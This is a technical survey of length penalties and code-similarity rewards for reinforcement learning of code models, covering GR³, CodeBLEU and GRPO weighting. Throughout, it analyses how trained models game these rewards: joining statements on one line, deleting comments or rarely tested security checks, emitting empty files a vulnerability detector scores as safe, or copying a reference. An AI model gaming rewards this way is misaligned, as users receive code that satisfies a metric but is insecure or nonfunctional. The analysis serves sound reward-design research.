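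Some tasks call for only one line of output. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) describes training a model to supply the next line of a file. The model often continued for several lines or wrote a large part of the file. Since every token in a rollout shares the same advantage, rewarding a correct first line also reinforced whatever followed it. The researchers added a strict length reward to stop this and report more stable training and faster convergence.

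### Scores relative to other rollouts

A fixed reference length may be unavailable, or wrong for the problem. The alternative is to compare each rollout with its group. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model, gives each response a score based on its position between the shortest and longest in the group:

$$s_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

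A correct response receives $s_i$, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest response in the group to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong response receives $s_i$ if it is negative and 0 otherwise. The trainer multiplies this length score by a weight and adds it to the task reward, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. If the weight is below 2, a correct response always scores higher than a wrong one in the same group. When every response in a group is wrong, the shorter ones still score higher.

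Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply instead of adding. Their method, GR³ (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), computes

$$\hat{R}_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}}$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the group's average length. A failure with a task reward of 0 stays at 0 whatever its length, and a correct response always stays above 0. With pass-or-fail rewards, this amounts to a penalty on successes only. With graded rewards, the pressure to be brief increases with the quality of the response, so the designer doesn't have to choose a cut-off for success.

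The table shows each form applied to the program lengths of four rollouts, with a reference length of 20 lines. The floor subtracts 3 from the reward for programs under 10 lines, and the band subtracts 0.5 for programs shorter than half or longer than twice the reference length. The range score comes from *Kimi k1.5* and has a weight of 1, and GR³ uses $\alpha = 0.33$.

| Rollout | Proportional, λ = 0.2 | Proportional, λ = 0.5 | Floor | Band | Range score | GR³ |
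|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct, 20 lines | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.79 |
| correct, 50 lines | 0.50 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| fails, empty | 0 | 0 | −3 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| fails, 30 lines | −0.30 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |

Only the proportional penalty at 0.5 ranks the empty program above a correct one. In GRPO, the empty program would have an advantage of +0.28 and the correct 50-line program −0.28. The floor and the band are the only forms that rank the empty program below the 30-line failure, which may contain a useful start. GR³ removes the incentive to write nothing, but it doesn't penalise an empty program. If the main reward comes from a vulnerability detector that gives an empty file a reward of 1, GR³ leaves that file with the highest possible score.

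Li and colleagues tested additive penalties of several strengths. In every case the model quickly shortened its responses and its task reward fell, while the multiplicative version kept improving. They also tried the range score, but training collapsed, which they attribute to its additive form. *Kimi k1.5* reports that the penalty could slow early training, so its recipe starts without it and adds a constant penalty later. That delay seems sensible because groups of failures are most common at the start.

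For code, Li and colleagues trained two small reasoning models for 800 steps. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench and MultiPL-E, a benchmark that covers many programming languages.

| Training | LiveCodeBench score | Tokens | MultiPL-E score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37.7 | 11,496 | 69.7 | 4,121 |
| GRPO | 42.4 | 10,956 | 71.1 | 4,794 |
| GR³ | 41.6 | 7,504 | 70.9 | 2,127 |

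GR³ used 32% and 56% fewer tokens than ordinary GRPO and lost less than a point on each benchmark. The 1.5-billion-parameter model used 28% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench and scored slightly higher, 24.9 against 23.4. On mathematics, the method often improved accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter responses concentrate the training signal on the steps that matter. This is plausible, but the scores alone don't establish it.

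The penalty strength $\alpha$ still needs tuning. With $\alpha = 1$, responses became much shorter but the model improved less, and values below 0.33 gave longer responses without consistent gains. Early in training, the group looks for the largest $\alpha$ at which a response with the top task reward and average length almost always keeps a non-negative advantage.

No value of $\alpha$ can protect every correct response, because when all the responses in a group are correct, the longer ones must score below the group average. Li and colleagues therefore discard such groups. They also found a related problem in an earlier method that divides the length difference by the spread of lengths before applying the penalty. On easy problems the lengths are nearly equal, so a few extra tokens incur a large penalty. At the stronger of two settings, that method scored 60.5 on MATH500, a set of mostly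 easier mathematics problems, against 87.2 for ordinary GRPO.

### Program length and response length

The token counts in these experiments include the model's reasoning, so the savings on LiveCodeBench could come entirely from shorter reasoning, with programs as long as before. *Kimi k1.5* also aims to limit reasoning that grows too long and uses too much compute during training.

*DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is even further from a penalty on programs. Trainers set a maximum response length and cut off anything longer. Giving every cut-off response a bad reward adds noise, because the reasoning may have been sound. *DAPO* introduces the penalty gradually:

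$$L = \begin{cases} 0 & \ell \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - \ell}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < \ell \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & \ell > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

The penalty takes half a point from a response of 18,432 tokens and nothing from one of 5,000 tokens, whether its program has ten lines or 300. In training on mathematics problems, adding this penalty raised the score on a competition exam from 38 to 41. The techniques were added one after another, so the gain depends partly on those already in place.

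To control the program's length, a trainer has to extract the final code and measure it separately. A designer could even penalize long programs while giving the small bonus for longer reasoning that Chen and colleagues use in COBALT.

### Ways to satisfy a length measure

A model can also reduce a measured length without removing any waste. Python allows several simple statements on one line if semicolons separate them:

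```
total = 0            total = 0; count = 0; names = []
count = 0
names = []
```

The version on the right has a third of the lines and the same syntax tree. Python's tokenizer counts 13 tokens in each, because the semicolons replace line breaks that also count as tokens. A penalty on line count would reward this change, although it makes the code harder to read.

Different measures leave different gaps, as the table shows. Tokens here are the language model's own.

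| Change to the program | Lines | Tokens | Characters | Statements in the syntax tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| join statements on one line | fewer | about the same | about the same | same |
| shorten variable names | same | same or fewer | fewer | same |
| delete comments | usually fewer | fewer | fewer | same |
| pack several steps into one expression | fewer | often fewer | often fewer | fewer |
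| delete an input check | fewer | fewer | fewer | fewer |

A trainer can close some of the gaps by rebuilding the program's text from its syntax tree before counting, which puts each statement on its own line and drops the comments. Combining measures also helps. *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) uses 13 readability measures to keep artificially complicated benchmark programs readable. They include total tokens, lines of code and the largest number of tokens on one line. In the example above, that last measure rises from 5 to 13 while the line count falls. The paper uses these measures to build a benchmark, and a model trained against them might find other gaps.

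If a length term counts comments, deleting them is the safest way for the model to improve its score, because this can't make a test fail. If the term ignores comments, the model can add any number of them without penalty. A separate limit on the share of comment lines would avoid both extremes, but it would add another parameter to set.

Input checks are a more serious case because they may protect the program. Suppose a program with a 20-line reference contains a three-line check. With $\lambda = 0.2$, deleting the check reduces the length penalty by 0.2 × 3/20 = 0.03. If the tests exercise the check with probability $p$, and the program fails without it, keeping the check increases the expected reward only when $p$ exceeds 0.03. GR³ at $\alpha = 0.33$ gives almost the same advantage to deleting the check in a group that averages 20 lines. Tests alone slightly favour adding a check that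 might matter. A length term reverses this preference for checks that tests rarely exercise, which include many security checks. None of the measures in the table can distinguish a useless check from a necessary one, so protecting necessary checks requires better tests or a detector for missing checks.

Correct solutions that need more code than the reference are another hard case. The reference may omit a special case, or use a library that the model's solution doesn't. A proportional penalty or a band then penalizes the model because the reference is shorter. A group-relative score works better here. If the only correct program in a group has 50 lines and three failures have 20 each, GR³ gives the correct program 0.625 and the others 0. The correct program's advantage is +1.73, the same as without any length term.

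A preference for shorter programs can do harm even when it only breaks ties. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) analyses a genetic programming problem where a program has to gain several pieces before its fitness improves at all. Random changes can accumulate all the pieces if nothing controls size, but selection for smaller programs of equal fitness keeps removing them. A language model writes a whole program in one attempt, so it doesn't have to accumulate pieces in the same way. The danger is probably greater for an agent that extends a program over many steps and receives a reward at each one.

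### Rewarding code quality instead

A designer can also penalise recognisable faults and leave length alone. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, built a library that combines existing analysers with new checks for unused code, excessive complexity, security weaknesses, slow operations and poor error handling. Each finding has a weight from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical fault. If the weights add up to $W$, the quality score is

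$$Q = \frac{1}{1 + W}$$

The full reward was 0.2 for correct formatting, 0.3 for the share of tests passed and 0.5 for quality. The researchers trained three small models on 200 synthetic Python problems, most of which involved improving existing code. They compared each model with a version trained without the quality reward.

| Model | Quality without | Quality with | Tests passed without | Tests passed with |
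|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 56.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 30.5% | 21.7% |

Robeyns and Aitchison report that the code also became shorter on average, but they give no figure. Expert annotators, who didn't know which model wrote each program, preferred the quality-trained version of Qwen in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. Their preference is stronger evidence than the analyser's score, since the model was trained to raise that score.

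OLMo's drop in correctness is consistent with the reward weights. Its gain in quality added 0.5 × 0.073 = 0.037 to the reward, while its drop in test results subtracted only 0.3 × 0.088 = 0.026. The reward could also favour a program that does nothing. If it were well formatted and the analyser found no fault in it, such a program would score 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, while a program with OLMo's average quality and test results would score 0.69 even with full marks for formatting. A correct, well-formatted program scores higher than the empty one whenever its quality exceeds 0.4, so the reward gives stronger models much less incentive to produce empty programs.

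Several published examples illustrate why code often gets shorter as its quality improves. The quality-trained Qwen dropped an unused import in one program and an unnecessary variable in another. But its version of a function that multiplies a list of numbers grew from 14 to 20 non-blank lines, with added type annotations, comments, input checks and an unused import.

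## Structural-similarity scores and what they miss

A length term gives the same score to any two programs of equal size, even if one sorts a list and the other does nothing useful. A similarity term can often tell them apart. *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) defined two of the similarity scores that trainers now use. The metric was meant to be a better way to compare systems that write code, and other researchers later turned parts of it into rewards.

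### Matched subtrees and data flow

CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of four scores:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}} + \gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} + \delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

BLEU comes from machine translation and measures how many of a program's short token sequences also occur in the reference. The weighted version counts keywords such as `return` five times as heavily as other tokens. The third score compares the two programs' syntax trees, and the fourth compares how data flows between their variables. Ren and colleagues first weighted the four scores equally but recommend weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which agreed better with human ratings. People training models often use only the structural scores. Wu and colleagues use the tree score alone, and Shojaee and colleagues use the tree and data-flow scores.

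To compute the tree score, a parser turns both programs into ASTs, and the procedure drops the leaves, which hold names, constants and operators. It then lists every subtree, meaning a node together with everything below it. The score is

$$\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} = \frac{\text{reference subtrees that the program matches}}{\text{all subtrees in the reference}}$$

If a subtree occurs twice in the reference, it can count as matched at most twice.

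Below, the reference is on the left. The program on the right adds a check for a missing value.

```
def larger(a, b):        def larger(a, b):
    if a > b:                if a is None:
        return a                 return b
    return b                 if a > b:
                                 return a
                             return b
```

Python's own parser gives the reference seven subtrees, whose top nodes are the module, the function, its argument list, the `If`, the comparison and the two `Return` statements. (CodeBLEU uses a different parser, tree-sitter, so its counts would differ somewhat.) The program on the right matches five of them. The function and module subtrees no longer match because each includes all the code inside it, and both now contain the new check. The score is 5/7, or 0.71.

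The data-flow score has the same form:

$$\text{Match}_{\text{df}} = \frac{\text{reference data-flow items that the program matches}}{\text{all data-flow items in the reference}}$$

Each item records one occurrence of a variable and where its value comes from. Numbers replace the variable names in order of first appearance. The reference has six items: two parameters, whose values come from outside, and four later uses that take their values from the parameters. The right-hand program has eight items, which include all six of the reference's, so it scores 1.00.

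A program can score well on either measure without compiling, because tree-sitter builds a tree even from broken code. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a program with a missing brace, a wrong type and an undeclared variable still matches 13 of 21 subtrees and two of three data-flow items.

### Cosines, overlaps and edit distances

Ouyang and colleagues count features of the tree instead of matching whole subtrees. The features are the number of nodes of each type, the number of parent-child pairs of each type, and the tree's greatest depth. Each program becomes a list of counts, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, $u$ and $v$:

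$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

For the pair above, the cosine is 0.96. This calculation leaves out the markers that Python attaches to every name it reads, and gives the root a depth of 0. The group's full similarity reward is 0.7 times this cosine plus 0.3 times a second cosine, which compares runs of one to three tokens and gives rarer runs more weight.

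A cosine measures the proportions of a program more than its size. If the program contained a second copy of `larger` under another name, almost every count would double, but the score would still be 0.97. This gap is serious because copying caused nearly all the growth in verbosity that Orlanski and colleagues measured in coding agents.

Shi and colleagues compare the class and function signatures in the program and the reference, including parameters and position in the hierarchy. Their score is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of signatures found in both divided by the number found in either. If the reference has the signatures A, B and C and the program has A, B and D, they share two of four and the score is 0.5. Both versions of `larger` have the same signature, so they score 1.00. This was a sensible choice for code skeletons, whose function bodies are all `pass`, but it would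 not compare the bodies of finished functions.

Tree edit distance is the smallest number of nodes one must insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other. Token edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the equivalent count for sequences of tokens. Adding the check takes seven edits by either measure, if the tree keeps its leaves and the token count ignores line breaks and indentation. To convert either distance to a score between 0 and 1, a designer can, for example, divide it by the size of the larger program and subtract the result from 1. The tree score here would be 1 − 7/21 ≈ 0.67.

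Shi and colleagues used edit distances only to evaluate their models, not in the reward. Training on the Jaccard reward still cut the token edit distance to the reference from 602 to 355 on their most improved model. But the precision part of CodeBERTScore, which compares programs through a neural network's internal representations, hardly changed, staying between about 0.834 and 0.840 throughout.

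### Additions that the tree score ignores

The tree score divides by the size of the reference only, so it measures recall (the share of wanted items that were found) and not precision (the share of returned items that were wanted). Suppose a reference file has ten subtrees, not counting the root node that represents the whole file. A program that omits one top-level assignment, which accounts for one subtree, scores lower than a program that reproduces the whole file and adds unrequested functions containing 40 more subtrees.

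| Program | Subtrees | Matched | Tree score (recall) | Precision | F1 | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| omits one assignment | 9 | 9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| adds unrequested functions | 50 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, reverses the order of the two programs, as does the Jaccard overlap. If the root node counted, each program would miss one more match, and the bloated one would still have the higher tree score, 10/11 to 9/11.

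Inserting code inside a function lowers the score, as the check in `larger` did. But the size of the drop depends on where the new code goes and hardly at all on how much there is. Adding ten checks in the same place would also give a score of 0.71, because the function and the module can each fail to match only once. A check added to a loop within a conditional within a function breaks at least four matches, while a thousand lines of new functions at the end of the file break only one. This is awkward for security training, where a good fix is often a small check deep inside existing code.

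The full CodeBLEU metric has some protection against padding. Its BLEU component divides by the number of token sequences in the generated program, so extra code lowers the score. BLEU also penalizes programs shorter than the reference. Trainers who use only the structural parts of CodeBLEU lose both protections.

Wu and colleagues pair the tree score with a length band that ends at one and a half times the reference's line count. The program with 40 extra subtrees would probably fall well outside it. They could have used F1 instead, but F1 penalises every addition, including useful ones. For the version of `larger` with the added check, F1 is 0.59, compared with 0.71 for the tree score. Wu and colleagues note that most security fixes add code, so a band that allows some growth without penalty suits their purpose better.

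### A bug, another algorithm and new names

The table below compares the same reference with five other versions of `larger`. The first two each contain a one-token bug. One replaces `>` with `<`, so it returns the smaller number, and the other ends with `return a`, so it always returns `a`. The next two are correct. One is the single line `return max(a, b)`, and the other renames the parameters to `x` and `y`. The last version contains only `pass`.

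| Version | Works? | Tree score | Data flow | AST cosine | Jaccard | Tree edits | Token edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `<` for `>` | no | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ends with `return a` | no | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `return max(a, b)` | yes | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| parameters renamed | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| only `pass` | no | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

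None of the six measures ranks both correct programs above both buggy ones. The reversed comparison gets full scores for structure and data flow, because the structure score ignores leaves such as the operator, and the data flow between variables is unchanged. Ren and colleagues added the data-flow score to catch bugs like the wrong `return`. In their example, a function that should return the mean of an array returns the wrong variable but still has a tree score of 100% and a BLEU score of 95.

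The version with `max` is arguably the best program in the table, but it gets the same tree score as the `pass` function, which does nothing, because both match only the argument list. Their cosine scores differ slightly, at 0.76 for `max` and 0.63 for `pass`. Nearly half of the `pass` function's overlap with the reference comes from the depth feature, so a designer would be wrong to read 0.63 as "mostly similar", at least for short functions.

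As Ren and colleagues intended, renaming does not change the scores that ignore names. The edit distances count every renamed token, so a correct program is six edits away and a broken one is only one. The Jaccard overlap falls to 0 because the signature includes the parameters. Naming matters more for Shi and colleagues, whose skeletons have to fit the conventions of an existing code base, so the overlap's strictness may be an advantage there.

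These functions are tiny, which exaggerates the differences. In a 200-line program, using a different algorithm in one function would leave most subtrees intact, and a one-token bug would be even harder to detect from the score. Tests would catch both bugs immediately. A similarity score's errors therefore matter most where there are no tests, which is also where trainers have the strongest reason to use such a score.

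### How well the scores track correctness

Ren and colleagues report a correlation of 0.977 between CodeBLEU and human ratings for Java methods written from descriptions, against 0.967 for BLEU. The tree score alone reached 0.985. Each correlation was calculated from only four data points, the average score and average rating of each of four systems. For bug fixing, there were only three systems. A reward has to rank individual programs written for the same prompt, which is much harder.

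Results for individual programs are far weaker. *MATCH* (2025) compared several metrics with the share of tests each program passed, using a dataset with about 24 generated programs and 100 test cases per task. CodeBLEU's Pearson correlation with the pass rate was 0.189, so a straight-line fit would explain less than 4% of the variation. Its rank correlations were 0.213 (Spearman) and 0.150 (Kendall).

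*CONCUR* (2026), a benchmark of concurrent programs, which run several tasks at once, found a similar overlap between the scores of correct and incorrect programs. Correct programs had a median CodeBLEU of 0.536, but some incorrect programs scored higher than correct ones. Most models scored between 0.45 and 0.58, and two older models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, scored 0.47 to 0.50 despite very low pass rates. Concurrent code may be especially hard to score this way, since a program can have all the right parts and still run them in the wrong order.

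Scores based on text alone have the same problem. The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that programs that behave differently from the reference often have higher BLEU scores than programs equivalent to it. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a task to join a list of strings. One model answered `set(['a','b','b'])`, which neither joins the strings nor copies the list correctly, and it received a BLEU score of 48 out of 100.

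Evtikhiev and colleagues also asked developers to grade generated Python from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. They tested six metrics, including BLEU and CodeBLEU, on one-line answers to programming questions and on classes that describe cards in the game Hearthstone. On the one-line answers, a gap of less than five points between two models did not reliably show which the developers preferred. On the card classes, a gap of two points was enough, but nearly all of those classes share one outline. ChrF, which counts short runs of characters and combines precision with recall, did better than CodeBLEU. The one-line answers contained little structure for the structural scores to compare, and each answer had too few grades to judge the metrics on single programs. The study therefore doesn't show how CodeBLEU would rank rollouts.

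The evidence supports using these scores to detect large departures from a reference, such as missing functions. It gives little support for treating a difference of a few hundredths between two rollouts as meaningful, but GRPO will treat it that way when their rewards are otherwise equal.

### Choosing the reference program

A similarity score can be no better than its reference. A known correct solution is the most informative reference and usually the hardest to obtain. Shi and colleagues used tested scripts from a real project, which gave them 732 pairs of regulations and skeletons after preprocessing. Ouyang and colleagues took solutions from a public dataset. However, most security prompts and most requests from real users have no known correct solution.

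Even with a correct reference, a structural-similarity score can penalise correct programs that use a different algorithm. *CODE-DITING* (2025) lists this among the general faults of reference-based metrics. Scoring each rollout against the closest of several references would help. A trainer could do this with APPS, a set of programming problems that Shojaee and colleagues used, which has an average of 23 Python solutions per problem. In the example above, adding a reference that uses `max` would raise the score of the `max` version from 0.14 to 1.00.

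It takes much less work to use the model's own answer from before training as the reference. Wu and colleagues generated one answer per prompt at temperature 0, the setting at which the model always picks its most probable next token. They dropped prompts whose answer had fewer than five lines, which removed trivial references, but this filter doesn't check whether the remaining ones are correct or secure, and many probably weren't. On CWEval, a benchmark that tests each program for both security and function, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B before training wrote secure code for 34% of tasks and passed 60% of the functional tests. The figures for CodeLlama-7B were 24% and 42%. The training prompts were different from CWEval's, but Wu and colleagues designed them to provoke vulnerabilities.

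A similarity term rewards the model for keeping the structure of the original answer, which is often wrong. If the original answer uses a broken algorithm, a rollout with a correct one loses similarity, and without tests nothing else in the reward offsets that loss. The approach relies on most original answers being nearly right and needing only local repairs. That assumption seems reasonable for a capable model on ordinary tasks, but much less so for a weak model on hard ones.

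When the task is to change existing code, that code can serve as the reference, so no separate one is needed. But it contains the fault the model has to fix, and returning it unchanged earns a perfect similarity score. This approach therefore works only with tests or some other check that the fault is gone.

Ren and colleagues' bug-fixing results show how misleading similarity can be, although they compared outputs with the correct fix, not the faulty input. Three systems had CodeBLEU scores of 81 to 84, but human judges gave them only 1.4 to 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. This is probably because a faulty function and its fix are almost identical, so a system can score above 80 without repairing anything. Exact match with the fix was a better guide to the human ratings than any of the similarity scores. For such tasks, it makes more sense to count the edits beyond those the fix requires.

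### Similarity terms and KL penalties

A similarity term that uses the model's own earlier answer holds the model near its starting point, as the KL penalty does, but it applies to finished programs rather than token probabilities. Shojaee and colleagues use both in their method, PPOCoder. They apply the KL penalty at every token and add the similarity scores once, after the last token.

Suppose the frozen model begins the body of `larger` with `if` 60% of the time and with `return max` 40% of the time, so its answer at temperature 0 is the `if` version. Training then raises the probability of `return max` to 80%. This raises its log probability by 0.69, so with the $\beta$ of 0.04 that Shi and colleagues use, the KL penalty for this choice is 0.028. The tree score for the `return max` version is 0.14, against 1.00 for the `if` version. The KL penalty is small because the frozen model already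 chose `return max` 40% of the time, whereas the tree score is low because it compares the program only with the reference, which is the `if` version.

The similarity term and a KL penalty differ from the first training step. At that step the two models are identical, so the KL penalty is zero for every rollout. The rollouts already vary in their similarity to the temperature-0 answer, and the similarity term favours the closest ones. This pulls the model towards a single program, a shift that a KL penalty would resist as it does any other change in the probabilities.

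This pull could reduce the variety among rollouts that GRPO needs. Shi and colleagues started GRPO from models with different amounts of supervised training. The models with the most supervised training began with the best skeletons, but their outputs were nearly identical and they gained almost nothing from GRPO. Supervised training caused that loss of variety, so this is only indirect evidence about similarity terms.

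Empty files show the opposite weakness, because the penalty for moving away from the frozen model can be too small to prevent them. If the frozen model ends its answer immediately with probability 0.001 and training raises this to 0.9, the penalty is 0.04 × ln(0.9/0.001) ≈ 0.27. A reward of 1 from a vulnerability detector easily outweighs it. The tree score of an empty file is 0 whatever probability the frozen model gave it, but this discourages empty files only if the similarity term has enough weight.

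A KL penalty works on any prompt but requires a second model to compute the probabilities, while a similarity term requires a reference program for each prompt and a parser for its language. The second model can also change during training, whereas a stored reference program stays the same until someone replaces it. Ouyang and colleagues updated their second model every 64 steps, which lets the trained model drift further over a long run than the penalty at any one step would suggest.

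## How the weights trade against correctness and security

A similarity term needs enough weight to keep an empty file from scoring well, but with too much weight, a close copy of the reference scores higher than a program that works. The range of workable weights depends on how the designer combines the terms. GRPO complicates the choice because its normalisation cancels the weight on some prompts.

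### Sum, product and gate

Let $C$ be 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and let $S$ be its similarity to the reference, from 0 to 1. Three simple ways to combine them are

$$R_{\text{sum}} = C + \lambda S \qquad R_{\text{product}} = C \cdot S \qquad R_{\text{gated}} = C\,(1 + \lambda S)$$

A failed program receives a reward of $\lambda S$ under the sum and zero under the other two. PPOCoder and SecCoderX use a sum, while the program-repair method CROCODIL uses a product.

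Suppose a wrong program has similarity $S_w$ and a correct one has a lower similarity, $S_c$. Under the sum, the wrong program scores higher when $\lambda S_w > 1 + \lambda S_c$, which means

$$\lambda > \frac{1}{S_w - S_c}$$

The similarity scores of a correct program and a wrong one differ by at most 1, so the sum ranks every correct program above every wrong one when $\lambda$ is below 1. In the earlier example, the version of `larger` with the reversed comparison had a tree score of 1.00 and the correct version with `max` had 0.14, so the sum gives the buggy version the higher reward once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.16. The gated form and the product never do, but the product gives the `max` version a reward of only 0.14, and it would give a correct program with no similarity the same reward as a failure.

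Keeping $\lambda$ below 1 is not enough during training, because pass rates also matter, as they did for the length penalty. Suppose a novel approach passes 10% of the time and has $S = 0.3$, while imitating the reference passes 5% of the time and has $S = 0.8$. The expected rewards are as follows.

| Form | Novel approach | Imitation | Imitation earns more when |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum | 0.10 + 0.30λ | 0.05 + 0.80λ | λ > 0.1 |
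| gated | 0.10 + 0.03λ | 0.05 + 0.04λ | λ > 5 |
| product | 0.03 | 0.04 | always |

At $\lambda = 0.2$, every correct program scores higher than every wrong one, but the sum still rewards the approach that works half as often.

In general, write $p_n$ and $S_n$ for the pass rate and similarity of the novel approach, and $p_i$ and $S_i$ for those of imitation. If the novel approach passes more often and imitation is more similar, the sum favours imitation when

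$$\lambda > \frac{p_n - p_i}{S_i - S_n}$$

and the gated form does so when

$$\lambda > \frac{p_n - p_i}{p_i S_i - p_n S_n}$$

If the last denominator is zero or negative, the gated form never favours imitation. The first threshold depends on the absolute difference between the pass rates, while the second depends only on their ratio. As an example, the similarities can stay at 0.3 and 0.8, with the novel approach always working twice as often as imitation.

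| Pass rates (novel, imitation) | Threshold for the sum | Threshold for the gated form |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 40% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 10%, 5% | 0.1 | 5 |
| 1%, 0.5% | 0.01 | 5 |

For the sum, a weight of 0.5 is safe in the first row but fifty times too large in the last. The weight is much easier to set in the gated form, where imitation can earn more reward only if the novel approach's pass rate is less than $1 + \lambda$ times the imitation's. A weight of 0.2 therefore can't outweigh a relative advantage in pass rate of 20% or more.

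The product behaves like the gated form with a very large weight. It overrides any advantage in pass rate smaller than the ratio of the similarities, which is about 2.7 in this example. A designer can soften it by multiplying $C$ by $0.5 + 0.5S$, for instance. This is half the gated reward at $\lambda = 1$, and GRPO's division by the spread removes the factor of a half. (GR³ applies a softened product of this kind to length.)

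A drawback of gating, however, is that every failing program scores 0, so a gated term can't distinguish between them. The similarity scores in PPOCoder were partly meant to make that distinction.

### When a detector supplies the main reward

The result of the comparison is different if $C$ is a vulnerability detector's verdict, because an empty file then has $C = 1$ and $S = 0$. Suppose the model's real attempts at a prompt are secure 70% of the time and have $S = 0.6$.

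| Form | Empty file | Real attempt | Writing code earns more when |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum | 1 | 0.70 + 0.60λ | λ > 0.5 |
| gated | 1 | 0.70 + 0.42λ | λ > 0.71 |
| product | 0 | 0.42 | always |

The gated form was the safest with tests, but here it needs the largest weight.

Adding the terms also puts an upper limit on $\lambda$. Suppose the reference is the model's original, vulnerable answer. Returning it unchanged earns $\lambda$, since $C = 0$ and $S = 1$. An attempted fix earns $0.7 + 0.6\lambda$ on average, which is higher only if $\lambda$ is below 1.75. The weight must therefore lie between 0.5 and 1.75.

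On a harder prompt, where attempts are secure only 20% of the time, the lower limit rises to 1.33 and the upper limit falls to 0.5. Whatever the weight, either the empty file or the unchanged program then earns more than the attempted fix. If $q$ is the chance that an attempt is secure, the limits are

$$\frac{1-q}{S} < \lambda < \frac{q}{1-S}$$

and a workable weight exists only if $q + S > 1$.

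The product and the gated form have no such upper limit, because a vulnerable copy receives zero reward. The product therefore looks like the best of the three when there are no tests, provided that the reference is worth imitating. A designer who prefers a sum can relax the lower limit by using a length band to penalise empty files.

### How GRPO cancels the weight

These thresholds compare expected rewards, but GRPO updates the model according to advantages. For a sum, Li and colleagues write the advantage as

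$$A = \frac{(C - \mu_C) + \lambda\,(S - \mu_S)}{\sqrt{\sigma_C^2 + \lambda^2 \sigma_S^2 + 2\lambda\,\sigma_{CS}}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations within the group, and $\sigma_{CS}$ is the covariance of $C$ and $S$. If every rollout fails, all the terms in $C$ are zero and $\lambda$ cancels, as it did for the length penalty.

The table illustrates this with four failed programs. Its last two columns give the advantages without the division by the standard deviation.

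| S | Reward, λ = 0.01 | Reward, λ = 1 | GRPO advantage, either λ | Undivided, λ = 0.01 | Undivided, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.2 | −1.34 | −0.003 | −0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.001 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 0.6 | +0.45 | +0.001 | +0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.8 | +1.34 | +0.003 | +0.3 |

When every rollout in a group fails, a length or similarity term determines the whole update, even if its weight is small. This is common on hard prompts. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, all 16 rollouts in a group fail 44% of the time. At a 1% success rate, all 16 fail 85% of the time, and all rollouts in a group of 64 fail 53% of the time.

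The weight matters again once one program passes. Suppose the program with $S = 0.2$ is correct. With $\lambda = 0.01$, its advantage is +1.73 and each failure's is about −0.58. With $\lambda = 1$, the correct program still has the highest advantage, +1.52, but the failure with $S = 0.8$ now has a positive advantage, +0.17, so training makes a wrong program more probable.

The similarity term's influence also depends on how much the scores vary. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that GRPO's advantage is biased towards the reward with the highest variance. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a standard deviation of 0.2 in $S$, the weighted similarity term's standard deviation is 4% of the test result's when half of 16 programs pass, and 8% when only one passes.

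Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the cancellation on agents rather than on code generation. In one environment, ALFWorld, the agents did household tasks in a text game and earned 10 points for success and none for failure. At each step the agent also predicted its next observation. It gained a small extra reward if the prediction was more accurate than the previous one and lost reward if it was less accurate. At the usual weight of 0.1, this extra reward could change a run's total by at most 0.1.

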